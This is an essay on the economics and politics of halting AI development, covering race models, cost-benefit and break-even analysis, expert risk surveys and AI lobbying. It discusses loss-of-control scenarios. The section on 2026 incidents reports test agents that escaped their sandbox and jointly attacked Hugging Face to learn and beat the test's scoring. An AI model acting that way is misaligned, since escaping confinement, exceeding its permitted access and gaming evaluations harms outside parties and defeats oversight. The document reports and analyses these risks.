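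In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms develop a technology whose danger depends only on the more advanced firm, so one firm's stopping does not reduce the danger if an equally advanced rival continues. A firm keeps developing as long as the percentage gain in profit from the next step exceeds the chance that the step causes a disaster. For example, it continues if another year of development would raise profits by 10 percent at a 5 percent risk of disaster, but at a 15 percent risk it would rather stop, provided its rival stopped too.

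Beyond that point, the outcome depends on how quickly each firm can see what the other is doing. If a firm's decision to stop is visible at once, its rival no longer gains by going on and stops too, so one firm can end the race by stopping first. If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, they may race until disaster strikes, since neither can count on the other to respond in time. A firm will also keep going if it thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops. When trust is moderate, faster detection can even do harm for a while, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop first.

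According to the paper, the model may also apply to countries such as the United States and China. If so, the risk reduction attributable to a visible halt might be large, but it would come from the rival's response, which a strict unilateral calculation like EPA's leaves out. A government that expects others to follow is betting on diplomacy. That may be reasonable, but the government needs evidence about the rival as well as about AI.

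A leading country could make the bet safer by offering its rival something in return. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, find that a leader can sometimes avoid a race by sharing other discoveries with a rival that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. This goes beyond acting alone because it is a bargain between two countries, and when being first is very valuable, it works only for some sizes of lead.

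### The danger from a country's own systems

The argument so far treats the rival as the main danger, but the leader's AI may be the first powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. In that case, stopping removes the nearest threat whatever the rival does later. Katzke and Futerman (2024) develop this reply in *The Manhattan Trap*, starting from the assumptions behind the case for racing.

Katzke and Futerman point out that people who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed countries. They argue that if this is true, racing is dangerous for the racer in three ways.

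The first is war, because a nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have a reason to attack the project before it was finished. The project would be very hard to keep secret because of the data centres and energy it would need. A rival that could steal the results might not attack, but then the leader would be paying for its rival's progress.

The second is loss of control. Only a system that improved extremely fast could overwhelm other major powers before they caught up or intervened. Researchers would have the least time to work out how to control such a system, and if it escaped, a system able to defeat every army would threaten its own country too.

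The third is the concentration of power at home. The few people who controlled such a system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which weakens the argument for building it to defend democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country does better to hold back if the other does, and better to race if the other races. In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that the other will too. This threshold is low, but it depends on the illustrative payoffs. If the other country is certain to race, racing is still better, so the model does not show that a country should hold back whatever its rivals do.

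In one of their examples, the United States could build superintelligence now with a 10 percent chance of losing control. If it doesn't, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which the United States considers just as disastrous whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about national survival would then build it, because holding back doubles the risk. If the chance that China would build it were 5 percent, the same government would hold back. The decision depends on what the rival would do and how bad it would be to lose to it.

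In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the claim that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. They argue that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If they are right about the second point, a country that races partly creates the danger it cites as its reason for racing.

Roussel and colleagues offer a way to put numbers on the disagreement, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for the ban. In the preprint's model, a country that races and wins faces a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Pausing removes that risk but makes winning less likely. The model expresses the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely. The table applies the preprint's formulas to a contest in which the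 winner takes everything and luck plays a small part. The lead is in the model's own units.

| Leader's lead | Leader's chance of winning, racing / pausing alone | Chance of catastrophe, both race / leader pauses alone | Cost of catastrophe at which the leader should pause alone | Cost at which the rival should pause too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% / 18% | 15% / 12% | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 73% / 38% | 15% / 9% | 4.3 | 2.8 |
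| 0.2 | 88% / 62% | 15% / 6% | 1.4 | 3.6 |

In this model, a pause by one country always lowers the total risk, because a racing rival is no more reckless than before and the careful country sometimes still wins. The reduction is small when the two countries are level and large when the leader is well ahead. With a larger lead, the leader also gives up less by pausing, but the rival is less willing to pause too.

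Unless winning is worth more than $540 trillion, or about 17 years of American GDP, the $4.8 quadrillion loss used earlier is more than 8.9 times the value of winning. By this calculation, even a country with no lead should pause alone. The result depends on the 15 percent figure, which probably overstates the risk of a $4.8 quadrillion loss because Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers that cover many bad outcomes short of extinction.

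It also depends on treating defeat as the loss of a prize, while the case for racing usually treats defeat as something much worse. If losing to the rival were as bad as the catastrophe, the country would want the best chance of winning safely. By the same formulas, it should then pause alone only if it would win at least 19 races out of 20 anyway.

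## Whether the size of catastrophic AI harm can be estimated

Roussel and colleagues took their 15 percent chance of catastrophe from surveys of AI researchers, while Jones assumed a ten-year risk of between 0 and 2 percent. A measure that pays at one of these figures can lose money at the other, so some people doubt that either calculation means much. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that "nobody knows how to estimate it", but also that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed not unreasonable, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

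### What EPA could measure

EPA also faced uncertainty, and its models could not explain the Antarctic ozone hole. But chemists knew how chlorine destroys ozone, instruments had recorded the hole, and doctors had counted skin cancers in sunny and cloudy places. Anyone who thought cancer responded less strongly to sunlight than EPA assumed could put in a lower figure and recalculate.

Analysts have proposed ways AI could cause a catastrophe, but they have no measured rates for the steps involved. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a process that wrecked the world's institutions would still need some further mechanism to kill all the survivors. Extinction could also happen without a collapse first. Anyone estimating the harm therefore has to say which outcome they mean. If the death of every American is a loss of $4.8 quadrillion, as in the earlier example, the death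 of one in ten is a loss of about $480 trillion. A policy costing the same amount would have to reduce the risk of the smaller loss by ten times as much to break even.

In a third possible outcome, people survive but permanently lose control of their future. This loss has no obvious price, and the value of a statistical life does not measure it.

### What the surveys found

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and it kept 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake. The respondents'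 median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, asked a narrower question. Its panel, which included AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests), estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. The experts answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or beat the best people at mental and physical tasks.

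For its earlier *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger. All the concerned participants were experts in the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The table shows these results beside one from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts that also asked how much safety efforts would help.

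| Survey | Outcome | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Extinction or similar loss of human power | No date | 10% median, 18.3% mean |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | More than 10% of people die | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% (medians) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% (medians) |
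| Forecasting Research Institute, concerned group | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, sceptical group | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion lost | 2030 | 21.5% for the most severe of 24 risks |

Some of these estimates differ less than they seem to. The percentage in the last row is much higher than the 1 percent that the forecasting panel gave for 2030, but the study behind it counts a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe. A million deaths, valued at $14.2 million each, would be a loss of $14.2 trillion, about 140 times as much. The study warns that its measures of harm may not be equivalent, and it describes its percentages as expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for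 catastrophe* (2026) opens by recasting the result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or "mass harm that could kill millions".

The forecasting panel also gave much higher odds for smaller disasters. Its median expert put the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62 percent. The same experts gave a 1 to 5 percent chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by then.

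### Why the surveys cannot settle the probability

Estimates vary greatly depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard using a version of the AI Impacts question. The average answer was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among researchers in 2023. People who attend a talk on extinction are probably more worried than most, though the wording of the question also differed. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts survey because those companies now publish less.

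Question wording also affects some survey answers. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median date by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes such framing effects as a well-known weakness of expert surveys. Wording made little difference on the extinction question, where the average over three versions was 18.2 percent, compared with 18.3 percent for the general version.

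Most of the spread seems to be real disagreement. Researchers' answers in the 2023 survey ran from 0 to 100 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts in general came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A larger sample would measure average opinion more precisely but would not make it more accurate.

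It will also be hard to tell in hindsight who was right. Suppose nothing terrible happens by 2100. The sceptics gave that outcome a probability of 99.88 percent and the concerned group gave it 80 percent. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right should then put the odds at only 5 to 4 in favour of the sceptics. Forecasters can't learn from thousands of repeated forecasts here, as they do with the weather.

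Other apparent confirmations may not be independent. The same paper on language models put the AI Impacts question to 241 models, and their answers clustered around 10 percent. The models learned from text that includes the surveys and news about them, so their agreement adds very little evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) synthesizes existing research, so it is useful for checking arguments but is not a separate measurement of the risk.

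Individual estimates are no more reliable. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. He called this a personal view and said the risk from today's models was low. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss in a set of video interviews with current and former employees of AI companies. The organisation behind the interviews acknowledged that people with something to say were more likely to take part, according to the article.

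### What the incidents of 2026 add

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania, outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored so they could beat it.

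In July, AI agents escaped a test and attacked a real company together, which makes it much harder to dismiss such behaviour as only a theory. The attack is evidence for one step in the argument for catastrophe, that AI systems will sometimes pursue a goal in harmful ways that nobody intended. It does not show that such systems would go on to kill people, or that nobody could stop them if they tried. An intrusion at one company is also far below the forecasting panel's threshold for a major harm event, which was 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

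The ozone hole was evidence that the harm EPA predicted had begun, and scientists could measure how far it had gone. The attack on Hugging Face was not an early stage of extinction in that way. Insurers would learn a good deal about the cost of hacking from ten more attacks like it, but not the rate of catastrophes. Each attack might also lead companies to improve their defences, which would make the next less likely.

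Everyday losses are easier to estimate. In 2025, people reported to the FBI nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime, more than double the 2022 figure. The forecasting panel's median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. A government could put the $24 billion difference into an ordinary cost-benefit calculation and check the forecast a few years later.

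This measurable harm is much smaller than the hypothetical one, so the total depends mostly on the part of the calculation that analysts know least about. If a catastrophe killed one American in ten, the expected loss would be nearly $400 billion at the panel's 0.08 percent chance by 2030 under slow progress, and $4.8 trillion at its 1 percent chance under rapid progress.

### When the worst outcomes dominate

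The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that extreme outcomes could outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis of climate change, even if they were very unlikely. Whether they do depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they become larger. The table shows two simplified cases. A disaster ten times as large is 20 times as rare in the first case but only 5 times as rare in the second.

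| Loss | Chance, first case | Adds to expected loss | Chance, second case | Adds to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1 in 100 | $10 billion | 1 in 100 | $10 billion |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 2,000 | $5 billion | 1 in 500 | $20 billion |
| $100 trillion | 1 in 40,000 | $2.5 billion | 1 in 2,500 | $40 billion |
| $1 quadrillion | 1 in 800,000 | $1.25 billion | 1 in 12,500 | $80 billion |

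In the first case, each larger disaster adds less, and the total settles at about $20 billion. In the second, each adds more than the one before, so the total grows for as long as the table continues. Economists call the second distribution fat-tailed. Weitzman argued that such distributions are natural when people have little past experience to learn from, because they are unsure about both the outcome and how widely outcomes could vary. He also assumed that a dollar is worth more and more to people as they approach ruin. Under those assumptions, there is no limit to how much society should give up to protect itself.

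William Nordhaus, whose Kyoto cost estimates Sunstein had used, replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, named after Weitzman's term for his result. He agreed that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the unlimited result holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and the value of a dollar must rise without limit as people's consumption falls towards zero. The second condition implies that society should pay almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin, which is not how people behave. Nordhaus also stressed that people can learn that a disaster is coming and change course.

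Nordhaus is right that the total in a national calculation about AI has a limit, because a country cannot lose more than all its people. Weitzman accepted that such a limit would make the result finite, but warned that the result would depend heavily on where analysts set the limit. That is also true here, since valuing each life at Posner's $50,000 would make the loss 284 times smaller.

Nordhaus's point about learning is harder to apply. Some members of the forecasting panel expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. They are probably right if AI improves gradually. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that automated AI research might compress years of progress into months or less, which would leave little time to react. The paper acknowledges that its evidence is preliminary.

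Weitzman's point still holds in a weaker form, because a small chance that the concerned group is right can add more to the overall estimate than a large chance that the sceptics are. If a government thinks there is a 99 percent chance that the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 percent is correct and a 1 percent chance that the concerned group's estimate of 20 percent is, its own estimate should be about 0.32 percent, nearly three times the sceptics' figure. If it gives the two groups equal weight, its estimate should be about 10 percent.

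An expected-value calculation uses the arithmetic mean of the probability estimates, which for 20 percent and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, the square root of the two estimates multiplied together, because it gives extreme answers less influence. The geometric mean is about 1.5 percent, so the choice of average changes the estimated danger more than sixfold.

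### Guarding against the worst case

If nobody can agree on probabilities, a government could ignore them and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. Sunstein's 2020 article *Maximin* argues that this is usually a terrible way to regulate, because almost any activity has some dreadful possible outcome and people would lose the benefits of all those activities.

Sunstein allowed exceptions. In some cases the worst outcome is likely enough, or bad enough, that an ordinary cost-benefit calculation would favour preventing it anyway. Maximin may also make sense when risks have fat tails or regulators cannot assign probabilities at all, but he saw difficulties if removing the danger is very costly or means giving up very large gains. New technologies may also bring what he called miracles, enormous benefits whose probability is as uncertain as that of the disaster.

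Research on AI safety passes this test fairly easily because it costs little and gives up almost none of AI's benefits, but stopping AI development fails it because a delay could mean lost income and cures.

Maximin also doesn't help a country decide whether to stop AI development alone. If the country stops and a rival continues, the worst possible outcome is still a catastrophe that kills the country's people. The worst outcome is the same if it doesn't stop. Because the two worst cases are equally bad, the government still has to ask which option makes the catastrophe less likely.

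### An experiment with a hidden threshold

Uncertainty can also change how countries treat each other. Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Players in groups of ten could pay into a common pool to prevent a disaster. Each player could buy ten chips for the pool at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Each player received €0.05 for every chip in the pool. If the group put in too few chips, every player lost €15.

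In one version, the players knew that the group needed 150 chips. If everyone gave 15, each paid €6. A player who expected the others to give their share had no reason to give less, since doing so would save at most €6 and lose €15. In another version, the target was equally likely to be any number between 100 and 200. Once the pool held 100 chips, each further chip lowered the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point. That was worth €0.15 to each player, or €0.20 including the €0.05 each player received for every chip in the pool. The group of ten therefore gained €2 from a chip that cost €1, but the player who bought it lost €0.80.

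The groups usually cooperated well enough when they knew the target, even when the size of the loss was hidden and ranged from €10 to €20. Cooperation collapsed when the target was hidden. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of possible targets and found that cooperation often returned once the range was small.

Surveys about the probability and severity of an AI catastrophe correspond to the size of the loss in the experiment. But the experiment suggests that governments may need to know which capabilities would make an AI system uncontrollable. If every government knew that threshold, each might have its own reason to stop short of it. Nobody knows where the threshold is, or even the range in which it lies.

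The game is a limited analogy for AI. Its ten equal players had to act together, whereas only a few countries build the most capable AI systems. A player with a large enough stake would buy the extra chip alone. Disaster in the game also followed automatically from the players' total, while an AI catastrophe could depend on one careless developer.

### Asking for a smaller answer

Break-even analysis avoids some of the difficulty because analysts need only judge whether a measure reduces the risk by enough to justify its cost. American regulators already use the method. The 2003 federal guidance, now back in force, tells agencies to consider how small the benefits they cannot measure could be before a rule stopped being worthwhile.

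A government using it doesn't need to know whether the risk of catastrophe is 5 or 15 percent, only that it is larger than the reduction the measure has to achieve, since no measure can remove more risk than there is. The survey estimates can therefore show what share of the risk a measure would have to remove. The table does this for three costs from the earlier sections: Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI safety and governance, a programme costing 1 percent of GDP, and a one-year halt when AI would eventually have raised income by 10 percent.

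| Estimate of the danger | $10 billion | $310 billion | $3.1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% chance that a tenth of Americans die | 2.6% | 80% | More than all of it |
| 1% chance that a tenth of Americans die | 0.2% | 6% | 64% |
| 0.12% chance that all Americans die | 0.2% | 5% | 54% |
| 10% chance that all Americans die | 0.002% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| 20% chance that all Americans die | 0.001% | 0.03% | 0.3% |

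The first two rows use the forecasting panel's estimates for 2030, the third uses the sceptical group's estimate, the fourth uses the AI Impacts median, and the fifth uses the concerned group's estimate. The last three rows treat every existential catastrophe as the death of all Americans, which overstates the loss if some of the danger is that humans lose power but survive. The table also does not adjust for how far in the future the catastrophe is. As in EPA's calculation, a rising value of life would cancel most of the effect of a 2 percent discount rate.

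EPA's estimates of the benefits of the United States acting alone ranged from $19 billion to nearly $17 trillion, a factor of almost 900. The AI estimates of the sceptics and the concerned group differ by a factor of less than 170. But EPA's lowest estimate was still almost four times the cost, so even people who disagreed about every assumption could agree that acting alone paid. The AI estimates give different results for the halt. On the last two rows, it would pay if it removed 1 percent of the danger, but on the first row it could not pay even if it removed all of it.

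If Jones's curve is roughly right, the $310 billion programme would remove about 0.35 percent of the danger. That is enough to break even on the last two rows but far too little on the first three. The programme would break even at a risk of about 2 percent, and here too credible groups of experts have given estimates above and below that level.

The $10 billion would never need to remove more than 2.6 percent of the danger to be worth spending. On Jones's curve it would remove only about 0.01 percent, which is still too little in the first three rows. But the curve probably undervalues the first spending in a field that has had so little money. Anyone who thinks the first $10 billion could remove 2.6 percent of the danger can support it without choosing among the survey estimates.

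Break-even analysis still requires a government to judge how much a measure achieves. People who study a particular problem, such as how to stop thieves from copying a model, may be better at judging this than at estimating the odds of extinction. The method also works badly for a measure that could raise the risk.

In the AI Impacts survey, 72 percent of AI researchers wanted more research on AI safety. Respondents split almost evenly over which pace of AI development would make them most hopeful about the next five years, with 34 percent choosing faster progress, 29 percent the current pace and 34 percent slower progress.

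## Who receives AI's benefits and who bears its risks

A measure can pass a national cost-benefit test and still never become law. The test adds up everyone's gains and losses, counting each dollar the same whoever gains or loses it, but governments hear most from people who stand to gain or lose a great deal.

If a safety rule cost five AI developers $10 billion in total and was worth $100 billion to Americans as a whole, its benefits to the country would be ten times its costs. But each firm would lose an average of $2 billion, while the average American would gain about $290 in the form of a slightly lower chance of dying. Each firm would therefore have good reason to spend millions of dollars fighting the rule, while hardly anyone would have a reason to spend a day defending it.

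### Small groups and large groups

The economist Mancur Olson developed the general argument in the 1960s and summarised it in *collective action* (Olson, 2008). People who share an interest are tempted to free-ride on one another, as countries are with public goods. If an industry has two identical firms, each keeps half of what its lobbying wins, which may be reason enough to lobby alone, but a member of a group of a million keeps only a millionth. Large groups usually organise only if they can reward or punish members individually, as a union does when a job requires membership. Consumers, most taxpayers and the unemployed have no comparable way to do so.

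The people who build AI also face its dangers, but their financial interest in building it may outweigh this reason to be careful. At $14.2 million per life, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth $14,200 to one person. A rich owner would probably pay more than that, but the owner's stake in the company could be worth billions.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted regulation by who pays and who benefits, according to *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of a book he edited. Wilson was writing about American agencies of the 1970s, so the AI examples in the table extend his scheme.

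| Who pays | Who benefits | Wilson's term | A possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people | Many people | Majoritarian politics | Public money for safety research |
| A few | A few | Interest group politics | Making licensed professionals review AI's work |
| Many people | A few | Client politics | Blocking state AI laws |
| A few | Many people | Entrepreneurial politics | Compulsory testing of the most capable systems |

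Compulsory testing is in the hardest political position, because the firms that pay for it are few and well organised. Safety research has few opponents, but no large group would notice if it went unfunded. DeLong also passes on an objection from another reviewer, who asked what happens when nobody knows in advance who will bear the costs and who will benefit, as is often the case with AI.

### Who gains

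Users have gained the most so far, at least by one measure. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American adults how much someone would have to pay them to give up AI chatbots for a month. The average answer rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. The paper estimates that the 115 million adult users together gain $172 billion a year beyond anything they pay, up from $116 billion.

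The gain is very unevenly spread. The median answer in March was $11.40 a month, or about $137 a year. If every user valued chatbots that much, the total would be about $16 billion. Most of the $172 billion therefore comes from a minority of users who would be very reluctant to give chatbots up. In a July 2026 update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* found that the value per user had fallen slightly since March, so any further growth in the total came from new users.

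Developers received much less than users at first. Collis estimated that in 2024 American users gained about $97 billion from AI tools, while the tools earned about $7 billion in US revenue, so users received about 93 percent of the total. That split is out of date, since Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported in 2026 that AI companies' revenue was rising at historically fast rates, along with their spending on computing.

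Investors have already gained from expected future profits from AI. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, was worth $1.2 trillion at the end of 2023 and is now worth nearly $6 trillion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The major cloud companies have also sped up their investment, according to Stanford HAI. This spending is a cost, but a firm that has already built data centres has more to lose if a government slows AI down. The Chinese state also has money at stake, since government funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, according to Stanford HAI.

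Users and investors would both lose something if AI were slowed. Investors would lose enough to organise against it, but the typical user would lose too little to campaign.

### Who loses

In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 65 percent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic age group, with 65 percent calling AI bad for society, compared with 57 percent of all respondents. These fears may prove wrong, and people can hold them while benefiting from AI. Half of all respondents said AI was good for them personally.

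If Olson is right, governments are more likely to protect workers who are organized. Doctors and lawyers have professional associations that can reward members and speak for them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that such groups could use a central AI regulator to hold the technology back, for instance by requiring a licensed human to check any AI output that competes with their work. Young people who can't find a first job because AI now does the entry-level work have no such association, so their losses may carry little political weight even when they are large.

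People who live near data centres are easier to organise because they can see the building and blame it for higher electricity bills. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres in the November 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. A town with a planned data centre resembles one of Olson's smaller groups because it faces a clear, local loss, while the risk of extinction is not clear and local for anyone.

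### What AI firms spent and what they asked for

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI and concludes that large technology firms are ideally placed to win favourable laws. Between July and September 2026, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported record spending on federal lobbying, at $2.15 million, $2.11 million and $1.53 million respectively. These figures add up to $5.8 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted $7.5 million because the firms use different accounting methods. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

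Much more money went into the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, a group that wants light regulation, had raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). As Olson would predict, a few people with very large stakes paid for a whole industry's campaign.

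His argument explains the other side less well. Public First, which supports stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Anthropic, one of the firms that stricter rules would bind, gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First's affiliate, Public First Action. OpenAI, whose president had helped fund the campaign for light regulation, also asked Congress in September 2026 for compulsory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

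Melnick's *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* gives an older explanation for why firms support regulation. It describes coalitions of "Baptists and bootleggers", named after two groups that favoured closing bars on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they sold illegal alcohol. One of its examples is American CFC producers, who endorsed the Montreal Protocol once they saw a profit in it. Melnick adds that the bootleggers are usually the junior partners. A firm may therefore gain from a rule without having caused it.

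An AI firm could have two motives for supporting regulation. If it fears a race, a rule that also binds its rivals lets it be careful without falling behind. The same rule might also keep out competitors that can't afford to comply. This second motive doesn't fit the main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, very well. The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, which exempts smaller firms. But it originally also barred states from adding their own rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and many technology firms badly wanted that restriction.

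### Does concentrated money explain the results?

The industry has often lost in open votes. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill. In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it. In November the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor announced changes that would let stricter state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts all three defeats. It also reports the trade group's estimate that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, and it shows that lobbyists also use national totals.

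Money was not decisive in the elections either. Leading the Future's allies spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, and he lost his primary even though Public First had spent $15 million supporting him. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, many of them in safe seats, as did 10 of the 17 that Public First backed. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both groups then largely stayed out of the general election.

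Public opinion helps to explain the industry's defeats. In an October 2026 poll reported by the Los Angeles Times (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026), 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Melnick calls Olson's theory "not so much wrong as seriously incomplete" because politicians fear unorganised voters who could suddenly become angry. He credits campaigners such as Ralph Nader, who didn't have to organise consumers. Nader labelled votes in Congress as pro- or anti-consumer, and rival candidates and the press publicised the labels.

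It is less clear which danger the voters had in mind. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question combined the two. In the ABC poll, 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 73 percent for AI hacking secure computers. A politician who wanted to please these voters might restrict data centres without reducing the catastrophic risk.

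Concentrated interests do better at stopping laws than at passing them. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the Democrats who won control in November have 56 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The president can also veto whatever passes. In Utah, a Republican's bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill's author unseated a state senator a few months later, with nearly 70 percent of the vote. Because the White House intervened, the episode is not simple evidence of industry power.

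Public attention may also fade. Melnick cites the political scientist Marver Bernstein, who argued in 1955 that most regulation comes from brief periods of agitation, after which agencies gradually come to favour the firms they oversee. Environmental agencies largely avoided this, partly because campaign groups kept monitoring and suing them. An agency meant to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened would have little to show the public even when it succeeded, and would probably need such groups even more.

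### The people a national total leaves out

The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population, so if AI killed everyone, a calculation limited to Americans would count about one death in 24. EPA's 1988 ozone calculation was also limited to Americans, but it probably left out a smaller share of the harm, because skin cancer mainly threatens light-skinned people, and more than 4 percent of them live in the United States.

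The ratio of global to American benefits depends on how analysts value foreign lives. One method scales the value of a life to each country's income, much as EPA raised its value per death as Americans grew richer. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's income, so this method makes the global loss about four times the American one. The other method values every life at $14.2 million, which makes the global loss about 24 times the American one. The table applies both methods to the programme costing 1 percent of US GDP, or $310 billion. The last column assumes that the programme lowers the risk by 0.0035 percentage points, as Jones's curve implies.

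| Lives counted | Value of a 0.1-point cut in risk | Break-even cut for $310 billion | Benefit on Jones's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans only | $4.8 trillion | 0.0064 points | $170 billion |
| Everyone, valued by income | $19 trillion | 0.0016 points | $680 billion |
| Everyone, valued equally | $118 trillion | 0.00026 points | $4.1 trillion |

On Jones's curve, the programme loses money for the United States but returns at least twice its cost to the world. A government that counts only benefits to its own citizens would therefore reject it, even if everyone agreed on the size of the risk.

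Including people in other countries strengthens the case for safety research more than the case for a halt. Research protects people everywhere, but only the country funding it pays. A halt also protects people abroad, but it delays AI's benefits for them. If AI would raise incomes by the same proportion in every country, a delay would cost the world about four times what it costs Americans. Under the income-based method, the benefit of a halt is also four times as large, so the reduction in risk needed to break even doesn't change.

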